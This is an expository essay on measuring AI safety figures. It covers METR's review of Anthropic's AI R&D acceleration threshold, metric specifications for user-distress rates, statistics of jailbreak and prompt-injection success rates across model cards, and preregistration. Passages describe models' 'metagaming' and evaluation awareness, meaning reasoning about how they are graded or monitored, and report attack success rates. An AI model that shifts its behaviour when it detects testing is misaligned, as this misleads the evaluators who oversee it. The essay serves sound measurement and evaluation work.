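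The public claim that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", is hard to interpret on its own. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrases it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. Falling short on that comparison would be enough to miss the threshold, because the policy requires a doubling against both of its baselines. But how close the company was depends on what "research" means. A figure just under 2 would put the company close to the threshold if the word means overall progress, but if it means research speed, the same figure would correspond to capabilities growing about 1.5 times as fast, which is well below the threshold.

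The private version, which METR read, points to overall progress. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, Anthropic makes 1.97 years of normal progress in a year, which is eleven days short of two years. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

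METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, and a model can speed up research a great deal without yet being able to cause a catastrophe.

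Anthropic's defense is that the quantity is hard to measure. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote after METR's publication that many of its conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. That is a fair reason for caution about any single number, but a weaker reason for publicly saying that the threshold had not been reached while leaving out the company's view that it might have been. The claim accurately described the central estimate, but readers could not learn from it how close that estimate was to the threshold.

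### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had eleven weeks of access to internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

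Outsiders can inspect one part, a benchmark index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main result, which is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

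That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The result also depends on how the analyst assumes difficulty is distributed across the test tasks. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, most of which fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that including newer, unreleased internal models raised it to about 1.9.

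The internal models also help answer the objection that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model arrived, and otherwise continued at the old pace. A single jump would raise the average for a year without making later progress any faster. METR's newer data points make a lasting change look more likely, but they don't rule out a mixture of a jump and faster growth. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the data quite well.

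METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as the biggest. METR's subjective judgment was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

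### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks in a securities filing, where misleading statements can create legal liability. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than observations of current models.

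The two statements are about a week apart, so Anthropic probably changed its judgment rather than its pace of progress. METR's documents came out that week, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

The earlier statement also fits the policy poorly, because Anthropic crosses the threshold as soon as it expects its pace to double. "May imminently meet" only makes sense if Anthropic thought a doubling was possible but did not yet expect one, or if it was counting only a doubling it had already observed. The 10 November statement clears this up by naming the condition Anthropic relied on, but it doesn't give a figure for the expected pace or a date by which the company expects to reach it.

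### Which terms decide the verdict

Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the July policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic maintains that it has crossed it only in expectation. Both positions are possible because the same evidence can support either one, depending on how one reads the threshold.

| Point to settle | Threshold not reached if | Threshold reached if |
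|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 1.97 is less than 2 | 1.97 is about 2 |
| Uncertainty | the whole interval, 1.5 to 2.8, must be above 2 | the interval need only include 2 |
| Models | all developers' models count (1.4) | only Anthropic's count (1.9, rounded up) |
| Baseline | Anthropic was once much faster without AI | AI had already raised the 2024–2025 pace |
| Timing | only observed progress counts | expected progress counts |
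| Cause | AI alone must double the pace | AI need only be a substantial cause |

The July wording settles the points about timing and cause, both in favor of "reached". But Anthropic has not always followed that wording when summarizing the threshold. The Opus 5.5 system card, for example, uses the phrase quoted earlier, "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". "Sustained" adds a requirement, since the policy requires three model generations of the old pace but sets no minimum duration for the new one. "AI-attributable" suggests that AI must account for the whole doubling, whereas the policy requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

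That second difference could change the verdict. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times. That falls clearly short of the threshold as the card summarizes it, but a doubling that is 80% due to AI easily meets the policy's condition on causes. Anthropic may only have wanted a short phrase, but a reader who knows the threshold from the card would think it harder to reach than it is.

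The baseline is harder to settle because METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, differs slightly from the one in the policy. Anthropic was relatively slow for part of that time, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it is. But Anthropic reports that its engineers' code output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. The period therefore includes some help from AI, which would make the acceleration look smaller.

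Whether the pace has doubled depends on the baseline, as some hypothetical figures show. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the index now rises by 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the old rate of about 15. If Anthropic had once managed 18 points a year over three generations without significant help from AI, the new pace would be only 1.6 times as fast. If AI had already contributed 2 of the 15 points, the pace without it would have been 13, and the new pace would be 2.2 times as fast. The policy requires a doubling against both its baselines, so the new pace must be at least twice the higher one. Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by publishing the period it uses and the rate it calculates for that period.

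"Expect" is also vague, because the policy gives no time limit or level of probability. Read literally, it would cover a company that expects its pace to double in ten years, though Anthropic presumably means something much sooner. The claim in August that research was "not yet" twice as fast covers only what Anthropic had observed. A complete answer would also have included the pace that Anthropic expected from its next models.

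The policy doesn't explain how to treat an uncertain estimate either. METR's interval for the benchmark index includes 2, and if 1.9 is the middle of the distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on the burden of proof, which Anthropic has changed. Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4, doubt counted in favor of "reached". Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic considers this threshold met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, so doubt counts in favor of "not reached". A company with a central estimate just below 2, which thought the true figure might well be above 2, would have had little chance of showing under the older policy that the threshold had not been reached.

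## Writing a definition that gives two teams the same number

Anthropic and METR could disagree about the acceleration threshold because its wording left several points open. A metric specification settles such points with a written definition of the figure, complete enough for a second team to compute the same number from the same data. It covers the six choices that determine what a figure means (event, unit, population, time window, measuring instrument and aggregation) and seven practical matters (rules for borderline cases, sampling, system version, error rates, rounding, uncertainty and an owner).

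### Deciding what to count

A stranger must be able to recognize the event in a record. A narrow event, such as an explicit statement of suicidal intent, is easier to label consistently but leaves out people who only hint. A broader one includes them, but reviewers will disagree more often about whom to count.

The figure's name should match the event. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section to stress that it measures only the metagaming that a model expresses in its written reasoning.

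Many events are first recorded as scores, so the definition also needs a cut-off. In Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts in one audit scored 6 or higher for "evaluation awareness" on a scale of 1 to 10. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the wording leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear. A transcript gets a 6 only if the model's awareness of the test seems to shape a choice it makes, so the figure would be 0% for a model that recognized every test but never acted on it.

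No short definition settles every case. A novelist may want help with a suicidal character, a parent may describe a child's messages, and someone may write about an attempt they survived years ago. A general principle covers unforeseen cases but leaves room for judgment. Two teams will apply a list of decided cases more consistently, until a new kind of case comes up. A specification can include both, along with a default for unclear cases. If the purpose is to offer help, it makes sense to include them by default. For a published rate, it is better to count them separately so that readers can add them or leave them out.

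The choice of unit depends on what the reader wants to know. A user rate shows how many people may need help, while a message rate shows how much of the model's work involves such conversations. Either way, the specification needs a rule for whether one person with two accounts counts once or twice.

The definition needs to specify the population with equal care. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* still reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time.

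Exclusions alone can decide a result. In October 2026 an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article on Reuters' reporting, says OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after linking, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough and still did not produce an alert promptly. Anyone who published an alert rate would need a rule for how long an account must have been linked before it counts.

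Time windows can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT put the average at under 15 minutes a day, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A teenager who spends half an hour on ChatGPT on three days of the week averages 30 minutes per day of use, but about 13 minutes per calendar day. A company must also choose between a single week, which may be unusual because of a holiday or a news event, and an average over a longer period, which can hide a short spike.

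### Deciding how to count

A company can run its classifier on every user or on a random sample. Including every user removes sampling error, but it costs more and means processing more private conversations. If the rate for all users is 0.15%, a random sample of a million users would usually give a result within 0.008 percentage points of it, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

How a company picks its test prompts can matter more than how many it uses. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's card that the earlier models were expected to do worse for this reason. Some of Astra's lead on that test may therefore come from the choice of prompts.

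A model's name does not fully identify the system a company tested. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 in one part and "no safeguards" in another. The card notes which of the two each test used, but a second team would need a list of the safeguards that were on. OpenAI's card warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those originally released.

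Retired products create a harder problem because outsiders can no longer test them. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published tests of 77 model variants in simulated conversations with users in mental health crises. It could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the API, because the consumer apps no longer offered them. Those models may have behaved differently in the apps.

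The instrument's entry should give the classifier's version, its cut-off and how much text it reads at once. OpenAI has acknowledged that the classifier it uses to block content sometimes underestimated severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. If a company also used such a classifier to calculate a published rate, the adjustment would raise the rate. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss some signs of risk, because they can be "spread across messages", as OpenAI noted in a later post. If the instrument is an AI judge, the second team also needs its instructions and settings.

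The aggregation rule has to account for overlap between groups. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so a reader can't add the figures to get the share in at least one, which could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

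Rounding can hide large changes when a figure is very small. OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. To two decimal places, that covers anything from 0.005% to just under 0.015%, so the real rate could almost triple without changing the published one. More digits would reveal such changes, but they also suggest a precision that the method may not have. A margin of error that covers both sampling error and the classifier's mistakes would help readers judge how many digits are reliable.

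Someone has to own the specification and approve changes to it. The product team knows the data best but may benefit from a better number, so an owner in another department is safer. The owner can also register the specification before anyone sees the results.

### A specification for OpenAI's distress figure

The table completes a specification for the weekly share of users whose conversations show suicidal planning. The middle column gives what OpenAI stated in its October 2025 post. The entries in the right column are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's practice.

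| Field | OpenAI's post | Completed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" | The user writes that they currently plan or intend to end their life |
| Borderline cases | No rules | Exclude fiction, past attempts and concern for others, unless the user also states a current intention; report unclear cases separately |
| Unit | Users | Accounts, each counted once a week |
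| Population | Users active in a given week | Consumer accounts, including teenagers', that sent at least one message; exclude test, business and API accounts |
| Window | An unspecified week | Every week, Monday to Sunday, in UTC |
| Sampling | No details | One million accounts a week, drawn at random before anyone deletes conversations |
| System version | No version for this figure | Default models and safeguards in use that week, with the date of any change |
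| Instrument | An unnamed detection system | Classifier 1.0, cut-off 0.80, reading whole conversations |
| Error rates | A warning about false positives, without rates | Sensitivity and specificity per account, with the number of labeled cases behind each |
| Aggregation | A share of users; categories overlap | Flagged accounts divided by sampled accounts; weekly values and their quarterly mean |
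| Rounding | Two decimal places | Three decimal places, rounding only at the end |
| Uncertainty | "Current best estimates" that "may change materially" | A 95% interval covering sampling and classifier error |
| Owner | OpenAI | A named head of measurement outside the product team |

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer value for this figure, and a new count would need some different entries. In August 2026 the company launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Users move there automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). If OpenAI counted only the main product, the figure would exclude these users, and any change to the age estimate would move people in or out of it.

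### Why the classifier belongs in the definition

Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real cases that it catches, and specificity (Sp) is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true rate, then:

Observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The term before the plus sign is the real cases the classifier catches, and the term after it is the false alarms. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, are real cases, and the classifier catches 80% of them. The table shows how the reported rate depends on specificity.

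| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 960,000 | 798,800 | 0.22% |
| 99.95% | 960,000 | 399,400 | 0.17% |
| 99.99% | 960,000 | 79,880 | 0.13% |

Improving specificity by 0.05 percentage points removes almost 400,000 people from the count, although nothing about the users has changed. If specificity improves further, the reported rate drops below the true rate, because the classifier then misses more people than it wrongly flags.

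Even a fixed classifier can produce drift if people use the product more. Suppose it reads messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 100,000. A user who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, so the specificity per user is 99.9%. If everyone starts sending 200 messages a week, that chance doubles, and the reported rate rises from 0.22% to about 0.32%. A specification therefore has to give error rates for the same unit as the published figure.

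### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

True rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the error rates. People label a sample by hand, and the researcher calculates how often the classifier agrees with them on the real cases and, separately, on the rest. In the example with 99.9% specificity, the correction brings 0.22% back to 0.15%.

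The correction works well for common events. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. In a hand-labeled sample of 200 add-ons, the classifier caught 52 of the 63 with flaws and correctly cleared 129 of the other 137. The correction barely changed the estimated share of add-ons with flaws, from 26.1% to 26.5%.

The same classifier would be useless for measuring an event that occurs in only 0.15% of cases. It would report a rate of about 5.9%, nearly all of it false alarms. The correction couldn't make that figure reliable, because one more mistake among the 137 harmless add-ons would lower the measured specificity by 0.7 percentage points, almost five times the true rate.

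Even a much better classifier needs a lot of checking. If reviewers examine 3,000 users who are not in distress and find no false alarms, they can only be fairly confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, which means a specificity above 99.9%. The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the reported rate is 0.22% and the true specificity is 99.9%, a company that believes its specificity is 99.95% will calculate a corrected rate of 0.21%. At 99.8% it will calculate 0.02%, and at 99.7% the corrected rate will be negative.

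For rare events, reviewing the flagged users directly is more efficient. In the example, about 55% of them are real cases. Checking 1,000 of them would establish that share to within about three percentage points, which gives a confirmed rate of roughly 0.12% of all users. The cases the classifier missed are much harder to count, because a review of 10,000 unflagged users would find only about three. A company could publish the confirmed rate as its main figure and give a separate, rougher estimate of the missed cases.

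Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It measured the classifier's error rates on a sample built around AI reviews and then applied them to pairs written by humans, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption". Its margins of error did include the uncertainty in those rates, which it accounted for by recalculating the result 10,000 times with slightly different rates.

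Comparisons between AI models are especially prone to this problem. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. One measure of a judge's quality, Se + Sp − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, one comparison confidently favored the wrong model. If OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's default model, it should therefore measure its classifier's errors again, even if the classifier is the same.

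*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes two further failures in a study of AI agents that handle transactions. An AI judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, but it caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect, so the zero was almost no evidence of the true rate. The researchers also could not properly correct the rates above zero, because they had measured the judge's sensitivity for each type of defect, while the correction formula requires it for each turn of the conversation.

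A trend is easier to measure than a level. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that subtracting one sample's result from another's cancels the false alarm term if the same classifier makes errors at the same rates in both. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is about 0.8 in the example. If true distress rose from 0.15% to 0.18%, the reported rate would rise by 0.024 percentage points instead of 0.03. But the relative increase would appear to be 11% instead of 20%, because false alarms inflate the starting figure. Companies should therefore report changes in percentage points as well as percentages.

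### Attack success rates

The definition of an attack success rate needs the same fields, the most important being the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k. For the same model and attacker, that is 9.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first had 392 attempts at each harmful request, while the second was scored on one response. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The researchers also gave an older model unmodified harmful requests 50 times each, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. The best specialized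 method in an earlier study had scored 88%, though a slightly different judge did the scoring.

The formula for k attempts is only a guide, because real attempts are rarely independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a success rate of 17.8% for a single prompt injection attempt in one setting without safeguards. If attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded about 98% of the time within 20 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% even after 200. One likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. In the extreme case, a 1% average could mean that attacks always succeed against one target in a hundred and never against the rest. The rate would then stay at 1% however many times the attacker tried. A company should therefore publish measured rates for several numbers of attempts so that readers don't have to extrapolate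 from one.

Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, a model that gives only harmless replies will appear to fail 63% of the time within a hundred attempts. The judge's mistakes can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. It reports a 60% success rate for one model, where it more often counts failed attacks as successes, and 46% for the other, where it more often misses successful attacks.

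The September 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic show how far definitions can differ. OpenAI reports the defender's successes, so higher is better, while Anthropic reports the attacker's, so lower is better. OpenAI also uses several definitions in the same card.

| Test | What counts as one trial | When the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak test | One attack | It does not refuse to give unsafe help |
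| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreak test | A budget of n attacks | Any of the n attacks obtains unsafe help |
| OpenAI, indirect prompt injection | One query to the model | The injected instruction succeeds |
| Anthropic, prompt injection | A set number of attempts | Any of the attempts succeeds |

The Anthropic row follows the definition the company used for Opus 4.6 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's September card reports prompt injection results separately for coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's jailbreak results cover the model without its production safeguards, while Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 rates both with and without safeguards.

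The published prompt injection figures for GPT-6 Astra and Haiku 5.5 can't be used to rank the two models. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections per query, so 0.21% succeeded. Anthropic's figure for Haiku was 7.1% within 15 attempts, more than thirty times as high. If Astra's failures were independent, its rate within 15 attempts would be about 3.1%, but even comparing that with Haiku's 7.1% would ignore differences in tasks, attackers and safeguards.

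Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define three things before they compare rates: what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, and under what conditions the attacker works. Choosing the goals is difficult. In one widely used set of ten "harmful" prompts about political activities, complying would, in their judgment, clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt. They considered seven borderline and two harmless.

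### Testing the definition with two teams

A company can test a specification by giving it to two teams that did not write it, along with the same saved copy of one week's records. The teams do not consult each other or ask the specification's writers what they meant. Each team calculates the rate and submits a list of the users it counted.

The company states beforehand how much the two teams' results may differ. Steps that a computer can repeat exactly, such as removing test accounts or applying a cut-off to stored scores, should give identical results. Human reviewers and AI judges vary from one run to the next, so some difference is acceptable, but it should be much smaller than the changes the figure is supposed to detect. If a company wants to notice a 10% change in a rate of 0.15%, which is 0.015 percentage points, it might allow a difference of at most a third of that, or 50 users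 in a sample of a million.

Two teams can report the same total while counting different users, so the company should also set a minimum overlap between their lists, perhaps 90% of each list. Suppose each team reviews the same million users and counts 1,500, but only 1,000 appear on both lists. Both teams report 0.15%, and they agree about 99.9% of all users because almost nobody is on either list. Yet a third of the people on each list are missing from the other.

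An ordinary week may contain few difficult cases, so the company should add invented ones, such as a conversation that runs past midnight on Sunday or a user whom the system moves to the teenage version on a Wednesday. If the teams disagree, the company finds the rule they read differently and rewrites it. It then repeats the test with new teams, because the old ones have learned what the rule was meant to say.

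Testing whether two teams get the same number from a definition requires detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. They ran new experiments because others' saved data was not detailed enough to reanalyze. Transluce, by contrast, released more than 50,000 simulated conversations from its mental health tests, along with the grading rules and over a million verdicts from its judges. Outsiders can use these to repeat the grading and the calculations. Real users' conversations are too private to release, so the second team would have to work inside the company or under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could then use the tested specification as a basis for the suitable criteria that an audit needs.

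Two teams can also agree on a useless number. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a definition that is precise but has nothing to do with safety. If both teams use the same faulty classifier, they will reproduce its mistakes exactly. Clinicians therefore need to label a fresh sample of conversations without seeing the classifier's labels.

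## Fixing the definition before the result is known

A company can choose a definition because it gives a good number, even if the definition is precise enough for two teams to get the same result. If the company has three reasonable options for each of five choices (the event, the population, the time window, the classifier's cut-off and the treatment of unclear cases), it has 243 equally precise definitions to choose from. It can try several and publish whichever gives the best result. If nothing has really changed, but random variation typically moves each result by about 5% in either direction, the best of twelve independent results will show an improvement of about 8% on average. Definitions applied to the same records give related results, so the apparent improvement would be smaller in practice.

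*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated how much a researcher's choices can change a result. It tested whether language models show anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and rules for outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Safety test results also depend on such choices. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. Detecting refusals by keyword instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

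Vaccaro notes that another run of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily try many versions and forget to mention most of them.

### How to register a definition

Advance registration, which researchers call preregistration, puts a definition on record before anyone knows the result. It has five steps:

1. Write the metric specification and an analysis plan.
2. Deposit both with a third party that records the date and keeps the file.
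3. Run the measurement.
4. Publish the result together with the registered version.
5. List every deviation from the plan, with the reason for it.

The analysis plan covers which periods or models the company will compare, how it will handle missing data, and which results would change its conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. A company could likewise disclose how many definitions it tried on older data.

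The third party matters because a company can backdate its own files. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes locking predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in a version-controlled repository whose history would show any tampering. But the owner of a repository can rewrite its history, so someone else also needs a copy. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted can hold that copy. The physics study also has a good rule for flaws discovered later. Researchers write a new version and keep the old one as the reference for the experiments they ran under it.

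Even with a dated deposit, the company may have already seen the result. It could run its classifier on last month's conversations one day and register the definition the next. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address the same problem in research that uses AI models as measuring instruments. They propose registering the method and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. They tested this on two tasks that they knew had no real effect. Sets of prompts and settings that had produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases in one task and 32 of 44 in the other.

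The second result, 73%, is close to what chance alone would give. Each test had 100 items with a true rate of about 50%, and any result of 53% or more counted as a false effect. A random result would fall below 53% about 69% of the time. The method therefore protects well against flukes, which rarely repeat, but less well against a definition that is favorable by design, such as a rate per message instead of per user, because such a definition will produce an equally favorable figure next time.

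A company can apply the same idea by registering a definition before the start of the quarter it will cover. That quarter's records do not exist yet, so the company doesn't have to wait for a new model.

Deviations from a registration are often justified. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and then realized that the questions tested factual knowledge. Gringras added new questions in an addendum to the registration and kept the old ones as a control. Readers can judge the change because both versions are on record.

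A list of deviations is most useful when it also gives the result under the original rule. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical information that models leave out, has a table comparing what the researchers registered with what they ran. They had planned to exclude empty replies but scored GPT-5.2's as harmful omissions. Under the registered rule, the predicted level of omission appeared in five of the six models, and the result for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) applies a much stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation downgrades every claim in the study to "descriptive only". That discourages casual changes but gives researchers a reason not to record small ones.

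### Committing to a secret

Some parts of a specification have to stay secret for a while. Attackers could use a misuse detector's exact cut-off, for example, and developers could train a model on published test prompts. A company can still commit to the secret part with a hash, the short string that also shows whether an archived framework has changed:

Commitment = hash(random string + secret text)

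The company publishes the commitment before the measurement and later reveals the random string and the text. Anyone can then recompute the hash from them. If it matches the commitment, the text is the one the company committed to, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash.

The long random string stops people from guessing what was hashed. Without it, if the only secret were a cut-off between 0.00 and 1.00, an outsider could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched.

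Anthropic (2026) uses hashes for a related purpose, in a public ledger of security flaws that its models have found in other people's software. The company can't describe a flaw until the maintainers have had time to fix it, so it publishes a hash first and the details later. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists no random string among the inputs to each hash. Omitting one is probably safe for long technical reports, which are hard to guess, but would not be safe for a cut-off, which is easy to guess.

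The ledger also shows why an outside timestamp matters. Its "Date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company computed or published the hash. An outsider who saved a copy of the ledger can prove only that the hash existed by the date of the copy.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the company followed the specification, that it hadn't seen the data, or that there was only one specification. A company could commit to all 243 definitions and reveal only the one that gave the best result. To prevent this, the company has to name the figure and reporting period in each commitment, put every commitment in one public list from which it can't delete anything, and reveal every entry by a fixed date. Anthropic's ledger meets part of this standard, because hashes are never removed and withdrawn entries stay visible.

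A company that commits to the individual records can still change how it defines a total. Three totals on Anthropic's page fell between October and November 2026 because the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, as it explained there.

### What happened in medicine

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. The main American registry of clinical trials opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication. Researchers must state their outcomes, meaning what they will measure and when. The primary outcome is the main one they use to judge the treatment. Replacing, dropping or adding outcomes later is called outcome switching.

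Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how well this works at five leading medical journals. They compared the reports of all 67 trials that the journals published in six weeks in late 2015 with the outcomes set before each trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the report disclosed the change. They sent the journal a correction letter for every trial with an undisclosed discrepancy.

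| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. That figure includes trials whose only fault was a missing or undeclared secondary outcome, but 13 trials failed to report at least one primary outcome anywhere. The researchers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

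The journals published 40% of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers they published included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal*'s editors added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* objected that registry entries are often vague or outdated and that planning in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". Their criticism of registries was fair, since one trial had three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol. But the researchers had asked only that changes be disclosed, so trials could still depart from a bad plan.

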